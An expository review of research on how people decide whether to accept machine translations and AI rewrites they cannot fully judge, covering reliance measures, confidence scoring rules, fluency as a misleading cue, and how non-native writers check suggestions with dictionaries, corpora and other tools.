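# How people decide whether to accept AI rewrites and translations they cannot fully judge

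## What it takes to rely well on a text one cannot judge

Machine translation systems and large language models produce fluent text in languages that their users may read poorly or not at all. Someone who asks for a translation of a letter, or for a better wording of an email in a second language, must then decide whether to send the result. Researchers in human-computer interaction and machine translation have studied this decision in experiments, most of them from the 2020s. They want to know whether people accept good texts and reject bad ones, and whether it helps to add a signal to the text, such as a score, an explanation, or a translation back into the user's own language.

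In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote emails with requests to professors or university offices, such as for comments on a personal statement. One participant, a Korean master's student with intermediate English, typed "I need your help and feedback." A language model offered her four rewrites of the sentence, and she chose "I would appreciate your assistance and opinion."

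Kim and colleagues remark that the new sentence is more polite. It also asks for something slightly different, since feedback on a draft usually has to be longer than a one-line opinion. Whether that matters depends on what she wanted from the reader. To choose well among the four, she had to know whether each one kept her request, whether its tone suited the recipient, and whether English speakers write that way. Non-native writers are often unsure of all three. Kim and colleagues interviewed 15 of them before building their tool. Six found it hard to accept a suggestion, mainly because they could not tell its nuance or tone, and they worried that it might change their meaning. One had stopped using a commercial rewriting tool because he had "no clue which one is the winner."

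### Who can see which errors

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how naturally a text reads, from adequacy, which is how fully it keeps the meaning of the source. A sentence can have either without the other. Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning are the main concern, because readers cannot detect the error from the wording alone. How well a user can judge each quality depends on which of the two languages she does not know.

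The Korean student has partial command of the output language. She knows exactly what she meant, and she reads English well enough to catch coarse errors of adequacy, such as a rewrite that turns her request into a refusal. She is likely to miss many errors of fluency, such as a stiff phrase, as well as a tone that a professor would find pushy or a small shift in meaning like the one from feedback to opinion.

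Users who don't know the output language at all can check little beyond whether a number was carried over, so they can miss even coarse errors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient the Chinese translation of a discharge instruction. When the output language is related to one the user knows, familiar-looking words may serve as clues. The English speakers who judged Spanish translations in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) had some of that help, though a familiar word might also reassure someone about a sentence that is otherwise wrong.

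A reader who doesn't know the source language, such as someone reading a foreign news report in translation, can judge fluency well because she notices clumsy phrasing. But she can't check the translation against the original, so she can detect an error of adequacy (a failure to convey the original's meaning) only if it makes the text contradict itself or something she already knows. She may therefore mistake fluency for adequacy.

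### Reliance, trust and the acceptance rate

Reliance means using a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system itself. The two often go together, but *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser and still decides that following their advice is the best option available. People can also trust an adviser in general and turn down a particular piece of advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do with a text, and even weaker evidence of whether they will make the right choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, points out that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

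Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are good enough for the purpose and rejecting those that are not. Over-reliance is accepting a bad output, and under-reliance is rejecting a good one. Schemmer and colleagues also use the term in a more demanding sense, for when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. The first sense, which applies to each decision separately, is the one that suits a translation or a rewrite.

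Someone who can judge the text has to say whether it is "good enough for the purpose", and experimenters hire bilingual people to do that. Ki and colleagues had five annotators label 40 translations and kept the 20 on which the annotators agreed most. This gives the experiment clear right answers, but it leaves out the unclear cases, of which "assistance and opinion" is surely one.

How often people accept an AI's output does not show how well they judge it. Suppose an AI system produces twelve rewrites, eight good and four bad, and a user accepts eight of them, so that her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy. If she accepted the eight good ones, all twelve of her decisions are right. If she accepted the four bad ones and four of the good, only four are right. If she picked eight at random, she would get between six and seven right on average. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022)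 use the same proportions in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showing that when accuracy and reliance are both 66.7%, the share of correct final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The range narrows as the acceptance rate rises further, and someone who accepts all twelve rewrites gets eight decisions right without having judged anything.

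*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three ways in which researchers call reliance excessive. The first, which is still in use, is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. The user who took all four bad rewrites passes that test. The other two tests are better because they take into account whether each accepted suggestion was correct. Under the second, reliance is excessive if people accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones. Under the third, it is excessive if bad advice overturns their sound judgements more often than good advice corrects their mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction formally. It defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, and separates that from the difficulty of telling one case from another. A person who follows advice at the right rate can therefore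 still do badly by failing to tell the cases apart.

### What people would have decided anyway

Splitting acceptances into good and bad still leaves a gap. Suppose a user accepts a good translation after a favourable score. Perhaps the score persuaded her, or perhaps she would have accepted it with no score at all. Schemmer and colleagues close the gap by asking for a decision before the advice and another after it. With two possible answers at each step (right or wrong) there are eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. In four of them the advice agrees with the person's first decision, and Schemmer and colleagues set these aside, because nobody can tell afterwards whose judgement the person was following. The remaining four yield two ratios:

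- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was first wrong, got correct advice and took it ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and got correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was first right, got wrong advice and held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and got wrong advice.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the two have to be read together. Someone who never changes her mind scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, while someone who always accepts the AI's advice scores the reverse.

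In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. The 100 people who got the advice without explanations switched to correct advice after an initial error in 29.59% of cases, and kept a correct judgement against wrong advice in 71.87%. They therefore gave way to wrong advice in 28.13% of cases, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. This suggests that they were reluctant to switch and had next to no ability to tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in reading the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. Participants' accuracy also fits the less generous reading, since it was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

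The two-step design has since become normal. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they examined, and the two ratios in about ten. The ratios don't carry over directly to translation. Unlike a fake-review detector, a back-translation makes no recommendation, so there is no "correct advice" to put in the denominator. Ki and colleagues therefore define over-reliance as changing a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the signal, and under-reliance as staying with an incorrect decision, both as shares of all cases. Together these add up to the share of final decisions that are wrong. Schemmer uses the same terms for different quantities, so percentages from the two kinds of study can't be compared directly.

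### Confidence, and a score that overpays for it

A signal may change how confident people feel as well as what they decide. Confidence is useful when it matches how often people are right, and this match is called calibration. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it snows on 90% of the days for which she announced a 90% chance of snow. Similarly, a calibrated user who is 80% sure of her judgment on each of a hundred translations should be right on roughly eighty of them.

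Mehandru and colleagues wanted one number for accuracy and calibration together, and took up a measure that they trace to the educational researcher Robert Ebel in 1965. After each yes-or-no decision the participant states a confidence c from 1 (not confident) to 5 (very confident). A right decision earns c/5 and a wrong one costs c/5. Confidence-weighted accuracy is the mean over all S decisions:

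CWA = (1/S) × Σ (±c/5)

The score ranges from −1 to +1. The table shows it for an invented user who makes five decisions about rewrites. The last column shows what she would have received for the same decisions if she had claimed full confidence every time.

| Decision | Outcome | Confidence | Points | Points at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a good rewrite | Right | 4 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
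| Rejects a bad rewrite | Right | 3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Accepts a good rewrite | Right | 2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Accepts a good rewrite | Right | 5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Accepts a bad rewrite | Wrong | 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 4 of 5 right | | +0.48 | +0.60 |

This user did something sensible: on the decision she got wrong, she had doubts. Bluster would still have paid better, 0.60 against 0.48.

This holds beyond the five cases. Let p be the probability that a decision is right. The user gains c/5 with probability p and loses c/5 with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is p × c/5 − (1 − p) × c/5, or (2p − 1)c/5. This grows with c whenever p is above one half. Someone who is right 55% of the time expects 0.02 if she reports a confidence of 1 and 0.10 if she reports 5. If she thinks her answer to a yes-or-no question is less than 50% likely to be right, she can give the other answer, so her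 best policy is to report 5 every time.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can maximize her expected score by stating what she really believes, and strictly proper if any other statement would lower it. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the linear score, which awards points in direct proportion to the probability placed on what happened, is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal". Confidence-weighted accuracy is the linear score on another scale. If q is the stated probability of being right and c/5 is read as 2q − 1, the points for a decision equal one minus twice the distance between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Announcing 0 or 1 always gives the smallest expected distance, and therefore the highest expected score.

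Probably nobody in these experiments was gaming the confidence-weighted accuracy score. Ki and colleagues, who adopted it from Mehandru and colleagues, paid a bonus for decision accuracy above 70% and nothing for confidence. But a signal can raise the score without improving the user's judgement. Suppose 70% of decisions are right, and a signal changes none of them but makes people one step more confident in each. Each right decision gains 0.2 and each wrong one loses 0.2, so the mean score rises by 0.08. Ki and colleagues describe high values as a mark of accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence, but the arithmetic doesn't support the claim about calibration. A rise in confidence-weighted accuracy is ambiguous unless plain accuracy rises too.

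The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to a 1950 paper by Brier. It is the squared difference between q and the outcome, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what the user says, and it is zero exactly when she states her true chance. At p = 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.21 on average, stating 50% scores 0.25, and claiming certainty scores 0.30. If the invented user's confidence levels are read as probabilities as above (2 as 70%, 3 as 80% and so on), her squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.126. Full confidence throughout would have given her 0.20, so under this score she does better by stating her doubts.

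The Brier score needs probabilities, but most studies collect ratings on a scale from "not confident" to "very confident", and converting one into the other is a guess. Studies can also keep a short scale and change how answers are scored. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a three-level scheme for students at University College London, and the online teaching platform Moodle has built on it. According to Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the level the student chose, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Because the penalties grow faster than the rewards, level 3 gives the highest expected mark only to someone who is more than 80% likely to be right, and level 1 is best below 67%. Telling students these thresholds also gives the levels a fixed meaning, whereas people differ in what they mean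 by "very sure".

### Verdicts and material for comparison

The signals fall into two groups, following Ki and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Signals in the first group are assessments of the text. A quality estimation system predicts how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with, and its prediction can be shown as a number or a label. Error highlights colour the parts of the output that a model flags as wrong. A written explanation describes in a sentence or two what is right or wrong with the text, or its tone.

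Other signals give the user material to judge for herself. Back-translation puts the output into a language she knows so that she can compare it with what she meant. In reference checking, she looks up an expression in dictionaries, text collections or search results to see whether people use it. A question table lists questions that a model has written about the source text, with the answers found in the source beside those found in the back-translated output. If the answers differ, the meaning may have changed in translation or back-translation.

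The Korean student's tool gave verdicts in the form of a score and explanations of tone. It also gave material for comparison: translations into Korean, example sentences from American newspapers, magazines and journals, and counts of how often a phrase occurs in such texts. The counts look much like a score, but a common phrase can be the wrong one to use with a professor, and the writer still had to judge that.

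A verdict is quick to use but hard to check. A user who can't judge the rewrite usually can't judge the explanation of it either, so she now has to decide whether to rely on the explanation. Material for comparison lets her do the checking in a language or form she can handle, but this takes time and still doesn't guarantee a true picture. Mehandru and colleagues repeat an old complaint that back-translation may add errors of its own, or may hide an error in the first translation by repairing it.

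Which signals help also depends on which language the user lacks. Highlights on a Spanish sentence show an English speaker where a problem may lie, but she can't read the highlighted words. Looking up expressions requires some knowledge of the language they are in. Back-translation helps people who know the source language, but Ki and colleagues note that it would not suit readers who know only the target language.

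The two groups are not fully distinct. In their question tables, Ki and colleagues showed the answers in orange where the two versions matched and in blue where they differed, so a user who looks only at the colours is still relying on a verdict.

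## Museum visitors judging translations without help

Researchers need to know how people manage without a signal to tell whether it helps. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Of these visitors, 71% said they never or rarely used machine translation.

The visitors played a detective game in which they retraced the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum. They worked from four messages, each in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, visitors rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the place in the message, and rated their confidence in that choice on a five-point scale. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

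The first and fourth translations were correct, so that visitors would start with some trust in the tool. The second and third contained errors. Each visitor met only one of three kinds, which the researchers assigned at random:

- A fluency error without impact makes the English read badly, but the reader can still find the right picture. In one of these, white speakers hang "from the aol" instead of from a tree.
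- An adequacy error without impact changes the meaning, but the English still fits the right picture better than the wrong one.
- An adequacy error with impact changes the meaning so that the English fits the wrong picture.

The researchers could study a bad translation separately from its consequences by pairing the same mistranslation with different pictures. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens," but *chicas* can also mean "girls," and the English version was "There were several girls in glasses." Some visitors had to choose between a display of framed screens, which was right, and an audience watching a picture of a girl in glasses. For others, the right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so the mistranslation did no harm.

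### What the visitors noticed

The results depended heavily on how much Spanish the visitors said they knew. In the table, "no" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference from the correct translations.

| Spanish | Visitors | Rated fluency errors lower | Rated adequacy errors lower | Chose worse after errors with impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
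| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the statistical model, an adequacy error with impact cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth, enough to take someone from 90% right to about 50%. Yet visitors were about as sure of their choice after a misleading translation as after a good one. The type of error made no detectable difference to their confidence, which was somewhat higher among those who knew more Spanish.

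The result for visitors who knew no Spanish is puzzling, because a fluency error is visible in the English alone. Native English speakers had noticed these errors when the researchers tested the sentences beforehand. But there were few such visitors in the museum. If random assignment split the group evenly, only about 21 of them saw fluency errors, two each, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

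The visitors may also have noticed an odd phrase and attributed it to the writer. The people who tried out the sentences judged how fluent the English was, whereas the visitors judged whether the translation was right. Someone who can't read *instrumento de cuerda* (string instrument) can't rule out that the Spanish mentions a "bristle instrument". *Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022) describes people reasoning this way. In its 19 role-played chats, Google Translate translated between English and Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. One English speaker received a message in which the Tagalog for "okay" was left untranslated. The rest read well, so he thought the words might be slang from another generation.

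The finding for visitors with some Spanish is firmer because it rests on many more people. A little Spanish can even make their judgments worse. *Vi una historia cobrar vida* means that the writer saw a story come to life, but the English had "history" instead of "story", and a reader who recognises *historia* because it looks like "history" will think the translation is correct. Another of the planted errors was hardly an error. *Escuché los balbuceos de una pequeña bebé* became "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", which loses only the baby's sex. Visitors who rated that translation as correct had good reason to, and it was one of only four sentences that represented harmless adequacy errors.

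Only about a dozen of the 36 highly proficient visitors encountered each kind of error. The highly proficient visitors clearly noticed more than the others did, but the group was too small to show that misleading translations did them no harm.

### Following a translation for want of anything better

Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors with little Spanish over-relied on the translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident that the translations were right. Visitors with less Spanish were less sure of their choices and generally rated the translations lower, which supports the claim about confidence. But they may still have been quite confident, even if less so than fluent Spanish speakers.

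The part about having no alternative is harder to establish, because the researchers built that situation into the task. Visitors had to pick a picture and could not decline or ask the writer what she meant. A visitor who couldn't see the error in a translation and thought it only 60% likely to be right therefore still did best by following it. A direct test of the claim would offer an alternative, such as a human translation at a small price, and record whether visitors who doubted the translation chose the alternative.

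At the end of the game, visitors said whether they had gone by intuition, compared the Spanish with the English, or used their knowledge of Spanish. Those who had met errors with impact were more likely to report comparing, and those who had met harmless errors were less likely to. Xiao and colleagues think people began comparing after an error cost them points, but didn't know enough Spanish for it to help. This is plausible, but the survey asked only once. A visitor who started comparing after two wrong pictures had only the fourth message left to try it on, and that translation was correct.

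Outside the museum, people often lack alternatives, and Robertson and Díaz point out that many use machine translation because nobody is available to interpret. In their chats, participants could ask the other person what a confusing message meant, but often didn't. Robertson and Díaz counted 20 turns in which people asked, 21 in which they guessed and 60 in which they ignored the confusing part, sometimes because they had understood enough to get on with the task. The counts are rough because they depend on what people mentioned in interviews afterwards. They suggest that lack of alternatives is only part of the explanation, and that designers can't assume people will use a way to check just because an app offers one.

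### After an error

After the game, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to use the translator again. The mean was 3.00 after adequacy errors without impact, 2.90 after adequacy errors with impact and 2.81 after fluency errors. Both lower figures differ significantly from 3.00, but not from each other.

The two adequacy groups had read similarly bad translations, and in some cases the same ones, so the gap between them probably comes from choosing a wrong picture and finding out. Xiao and colleagues suggest using staged errors like these as training, since they let people feel the effect of a mistranslation where nothing is at stake. But the gap is a tenth of a point, the two means have standard errors of 0.21 and 0.20, and the question measured people's intentions only a few minutes after the event. A general reluctance to use the tool also would not make anyone better at telling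 its good translations from its bad ones.

The study is also limited because visitors lost nothing by choosing the wrong picture. People might take more care over a contract or a prescription. But visitors who volunteer for an experiment at a language museum may look at a translation more closely than most people do.

The fluency errors had no detectable effect on people's choices, but they reduced goodwill toward the translator at least as much as the errors that sent people to the wrong picture. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) reported a similar imbalance from a pilot study. Eighty-nine people in the United States read five machine-translated news passages and rated their trust in the system as they went, seeing a human translation after each passage. The fourth passage was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the third. Mean trust fell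 from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage and recovered with the next good one. After the misleading passage it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

The pilot had only one example of each error, and it did not check whether readers of the misleading passage realised, once they saw the human translation, that the machine had misled them. In the museum, a wrong picture made the mistake hard to overlook, which may be why errors of meaning counted against the translator there.

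### Fluency as a cue

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. According to *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers often treat that ease as a sign of truth. This shortcut is reasonable as long as ease and truth tend to go together.

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, compared how believable the output of neural translation systems of the time seemed with how accurate it was. Professional translators read English translations of recorded talks without the originals, and scored them for fluency and for how likely the meaning seemed to match the original. They then saw the originals and scored adequacy, or how well each translation conveyed the original's meaning. Believability correlated with fluency at 0.94. Adequacy correlated with fluency at 0.69 and with believability at 0.73, so the translators had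 gained little by considering the sense of a passage as well as its wording. Between 19% and 25% of the inadequate translations, depending on the language, were believable. In one talk, the speaker said that the negative of a film called "Sputnik" was downtown and had escaped a fire. The translators found it believable that "putnik" was "an interactive film", but not that "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", although the second version has most of the facts right.

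A smooth conversation can mislead people in the same way. In one of Robertson and Díaz's chats, a participant playing a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about experience with allergies. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny understood from the translation that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle them. The parent took this as an answer about the allergy and moved on. Until he saw the transcript, the nanny said he had understood everything. Such unnoticed misunderstandings were rare in the chats, but this one could have been dangerous in real life.

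Polished writing impresses people in their own language too. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain who had just written an opinion piece about social media while an AI system suggested text. The researchers had instructed the system to argue for one side. Most participants said they accepted suggestions mainly because they agreed with them, but many also admired the prose, and some took it as a sign of expertise. One said the sentences sounded like "someone who is learned or knowledgeable in the topic", and gave this as a reason for starting to believe them.

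Interviews can't show how much the polish contributed to each decision, but *Lost Before Translation* (2026) measured its effect on trust, using texts about artificial sweeteners that AI systems had repeatedly passed on to one another. Readers' trust rose from 3.56 for the original to 4.30 for the final version of a cautiously worded text, and from 3.19 to 4.36 for an assertive one. Their stated intentions did not shift correspondingly, which is another reason to treat trust and reliance separately.

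Readers sometimes prefer a more faithful text to a smoother one. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, an English source beside an English version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Some saw a version that was easier to read, and others saw one that kept more of the source's content. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher, at 5.85 out of 7 against 5.27. For passages from Marcus Aurelius, the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.23 and 5.21. The experiment used only two texts of each sort and tested the two versions at different times, but it suggests that people reward faithfulness when they can easily compare a text with its source, and that showing them the source is not enough when it is hard to follow.

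Fluency helps readers judge a translation only if correct translations read well more often than wrong ones. Suppose a system translates correctly 80% of the time, and 90% of its correct translations read well but only 30% of its wrong ones do. A translation that reads well is then correct 92% of the time, and a clumsy one 36% of the time. Now suppose a newer system is equally accurate, but 99% of its correct translations and 95% of its wrong ones read well. Reading well now raises the chance that a translation is correct from 80% to just under 81%. If the newer system is also more accurate, say 95% correct, a user who accepts everything that reads well will usually be right because the system is accurate, but she will still accept 95% of its errors.

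Translation systems increasingly make errors of terminology and meaning rather than fluency and style. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) used an automatic method to classify the errors that three recent models made on 250 difficult examples. Wrong terminology made up 47.7% of the errors, inaccurate meaning 42.3%, and fluency and style only about 10%. Polished writing is also becoming a weaker sign of expertise. Writing like an expert used to take knowledge or effort, and *Beyond "Made with AI"* argues that with language models it takes very little of either.

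The fluency errors shown at the museum were the least realistic of the examples, which Xiao and colleagues had to construct, partly by giving language models misspelled or incomplete Spanish. A current system would seldom write "the children's bros" for children's books. It is more likely to confuse "story" with "history", and visitors missed errors of that kind whether they knew some Spanish or none.

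## How non-native writers check AI rewrites with their own tools

Unlike the museum visitors, who had only the translation, the pictures and their own Spanish to go on, people writing at their own desks can open a dictionary, search the web or ask a friend. The 15 interviews that preceded Kim and colleagues' rewriting tool show how non-native writers use these options. Kim, Kim and colleagues first published the findings in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023), and Kim and colleagues added some detail a year later.

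All the participants wrote in English at least once a week, and 11 spoke Korean as their first language. Each chose a situation, such as asking a boss for a week off to attend a friend's wedding abroad, and wrote an email for it with their usual tools while thinking aloud. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so the rewrites came from products such as Grammarly and Wordtune, which often listed several options with no explanation of how they differed.

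| What the writers did or wanted | Writers (of 15) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for examples by human writers | 8 | Dictionary sentences, research papers, teaching videos |
| Translated a suggestion back into their first language | 5 | Checking its meaning and nuance |
| Valued or wanted a written explanation | 4 | Which option is more polite |
| Used counts | 3 | Number of Google results, charts of word frequency |
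| Valued or wanted a score | 2 | A percentage beside each suggestion |

The numbers add up to more than 15 because some writers mentioned several methods. They count the writers who brought up each method in conversation, and nobody tested whether the methods led to better choices.

Writers who looked for human examples cared where the examples came from. One relied on the Longman dictionary because its sentences come from native speakers. Another trusted teaching videos on YouTube more than a dictionary, citing the instructor's face, the number of subscribers and the positive comments, although a subscriber count measures only a teacher's popularity. Three academic researchers searched papers in their field, which are close to what they have to write.

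One participant liked the percentages in a tool called Writefull, and said he would take a score of 100% seriously but look at other options if he saw 50%. Kim and colleagues describe this percentage in one place as the likelihood that a suggestion is accurate, and in another as the likelihood that someone will accept it. A writer who mistakes likelihood of acceptance for accuracy could copy a popular error.

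Seven participants also used machine translation to produce rewrites. One method was to change only the honorifics in a Korean sentence, the forms that mark respect, and translate it again. Another was to run the same Korean sentence through several translation tools and compare the results. Both methods let writers do part of the work in a language they know well, but they still have to judge whether a more polite Korean sentence has produced more polite English.

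Participants with better English reported less trouble. One, who wrote about eight emails a day, had no difficulty picking the right suggestion. But another with the same self-rated level had written "The ratio of participants who are X is high" and got an angry response from an advisor, because English uses "proportion" there. Both words have the same Korean translation, so translating the sentence back would probably not have exposed the mistake.

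### Looking up "apply for leave"

One participant was unsure about the phrase "apply for leave". He knew that "leave" could mean a holiday, but feared that his boss might think he was quitting. He could check the phrase in three kinds of reference, and each would give him different information.

A non-native writer whose main worry is that his boss will read "apply for leave" as quitting can settle it with a dictionary. The dictionary lists "leave" as a verb, which can mean quitting a job, and as a noun, which can mean permitted time off work. After "apply for", the word has to be a noun, so the phrase can mean what he intends and his boss is unlikely to misread it. The entry may not show whether people write this to a boss they see every day.

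A text collection, or corpus, shows the phrase in real sentences. Some will use "leave" to mean permission rather than time off. In British texts, people "apply for leave to appeal" to a court and "apply for leave to remain" in the country. Once he has set those aside, he may find the phrase in staff handbooks and employment policies, which would show that people use it for time off in official writing. He will probably find few emails to a boss, because most collections consist of published texts.

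When a writer searches for an exact phrase, a large total proves only that many pages contain those words in that order. The total combines pages on unrelated subjects, such as holidays and court cases, and includes pages by other learners who were guessing. It can also include copies of the same form. Kim, Kim and colleagues warn that search algorithms and paid advertising could influence the results. Search engines return near matches too. One participant gave "I wish you are doing well" as an example of something to search for, but a writer who searches for it may land on a page about "I hope you are doing well" and not notice the difference.

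Even an accurate count can't tell a writer whether a phrase fits. Suppose someone writing to a manager compares two phrases in a collection of texts. Phrase A appears 900 times, 10 of them in emails to managers, and phrase B appears 100 times, 60 of them in such emails. Although A is nine times as common overall, B is six times as common in emails to managers. Counting only those emails still wouldn't show whether the tone is right, since a usual way of asking a friendly manager for time off may be too familiar for a new one.

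Low counts can also mislead. Many good sentences have never appeared on the web, so a writer who searches for a long exact phrase may find nothing and reject a good rewrite.

"Apply for leave" suits a workplace where staff fill in a leave form, but it may seem stiff to a manager who expects "Could I take a week off?" A colleague could quickly tell the writer which wording fits. One participant said that native-speaking friends usually say, "It is not wrong, but we usually say it like this." These friends compare the phrase with what they would write themselves, which can't be done with a count of how often that one phrase appears. Three participants asked friends or proofreaders about important writing.

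### Changes that a lookup cannot reveal

A rewrite can use only common, correct phrases and still change the writer's meaning. For *Exploring English for academic purposes learners' engagement with ChatGPT-4*, Du and Chen (2026) recorded the screens of eight learners at a private language institute in China as they revised their essays. One had written that high pay would let him give his family a good home, plenty of food and "nice birthday presents". ChatGPT commented that "nice" was vague and informal and suggested "thoughtful birthday gifts", which the learner accepted.

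The learner would have found support for "thoughtful gift" in a dictionary or a search engine, since it is a common phrase. But a thoughtful present may cost nothing, so the new word weakens his argument about the benefits of high pay. He also refused to replace a dash with a colon, because the sample essays on an official website used dashes as he did. He could not have used those samples to check whether "thoughtful" suited his argument.

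In another essay, ChatGPT changed the claim that people facing challenges "always work as hard as they can" to say that they "often strive to overcome them". It also added a closing sentence about how a blind singer had persevered. Its comments, as Du and Chen reproduce them, mention neither change, but they do describe adding a sentence, "There are numerous examples of this in real life", which is not in the rewritten paragraph. "Often" is arguably better, but the writer should know that her claim has changed.

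*Monitoring AI-generated English research texts* (2026) describes a check that could catch such changes, in which the writer compares the terms, the claims and the strength of the evidence with the source before accepting a text. For a rewrite, the source is her own draft, so she knows what she meant. She doesn't need a reference book, but she has to read both versions closely enough to notice "always" turning into "often", which is harder in a second language.

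### Using a translator alongside Langsmith

Writers often use several tools at once, and one tool may change how they judge the output of another. Some evidence comes from Langsmith, an editor for researchers who write English as a second language. Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) designed it to turn rough or incomplete phrases into fluent academic sentences, especially for papers on natural language processing. Their experiments showed that it helped non-native students write papers.

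According to Langsmith's user guide, writers select their field and the section of the paper they are working on, and the suggestions change accordingly. This partly addresses the problem of context, because a phrase that is normal in a methods section may be odd in a conclusion. The editor also gives each suggestion a "typicality score" to represent its quality, according to Kim and colleagues, but a typical sentence can still misstate the writer's result.

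*Use of an AI-Powered Rewriting Support Software in Context with Other Tools* (Ito, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) examined how non-native writers used the AI editor Langsmith to polish drafts of academic essays. The writers were then interviewed. Most combined Langsmith with other tools, such as machine translation. Those who used machine translation understood and evaluated Langsmith's suggestions differently from those who did not.

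One possible reason is that a translation tool changes what the writer compares. If she reads each suggestion in her first language, she can check whether it has the meaning she intended, but she may miss differences between English phrases that translate alike. She would see those differences if she worked only in English, though she might not know what they imply. If the tool also produced her English draft, she may have to choose between two fluent sentences that she didn't write.

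Ito, Yamashita and colleagues conclude that using several tools together influences how writers assess quality. This is plausible, but writers who use a translation tool may already differ from those who don't. They may have weaker English or worry more about meaning, and would then judge suggestions differently even without the tool. An experiment could test the conclusion by giving a translation tool to some writers at random. It would also have to establish which suggestions were good, to show whether the tool improved writers' judgment or only changed it.

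### One AI tool as a check on another

Writers can also ask a chatbot whether a phrase is right. *Challenges and coping strategies for achieving terminology precision in EMI medical writing* (2026) describes Saudi medical students, studying in English, who used search engines and chatbots to verify terms. One student would first work out a term from its roots, prefixes and suffixes and, if still unsure, check Google or ChatGPT or ask their father. Students said they compared the answers with course materials or asked classmates and instructors.

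These students used ChatGPT as one reference among several. There is little research on how well second-language writers do when they check one chatbot's rewrite with another. How much the second opinion helps depends largely on whether the two chatbots make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of the first chatbot's rewrites are good, and the second approves 95% of those. If it approves only 30% of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance that a rewrite is good from 80% to 93%. If it makes similar mistakes and approves 80% of the bad ones, the chance rises only to 83%.

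The writer would struggle to tell these cases apart because the second chatbot approves most rewrites in both. A dictionary covers fewer questions, but its mistakes are less likely to match a chatbot's.

### Accepting without checking

In a 2026 study by Mujeeb and colleagues, 35% of 156 Pakistani students reported accepting AI suggestions for their academic English without critical evaluation (cited in Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026, *Think Before You Accept*). The figure is self-reported and does not show how many of the accepted suggestions were bad.

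Learners can also describe their behaviour as more extreme than it is. Tao and colleagues cite Du and Chen for students who mechanically clicked "accept, accept" on everything. The phrase comes from one learner, who called the process meaningless because she would make the same mistakes next time. But she discarded two of the 26 suggestions she received in the revisions that Du and Chen analysed.

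The eight learners accepted 246 of 316 suggestions, or 78%. Five of them compared some suggestions with outside sources or with what they already knew. One of these five, the learner who looked up the dashes, also accepted 78%, so you could not tell from his acceptance rate that he had checked anything. Du and Chen did not grade the suggestions, so it is unknown whether the learners accepted too many.

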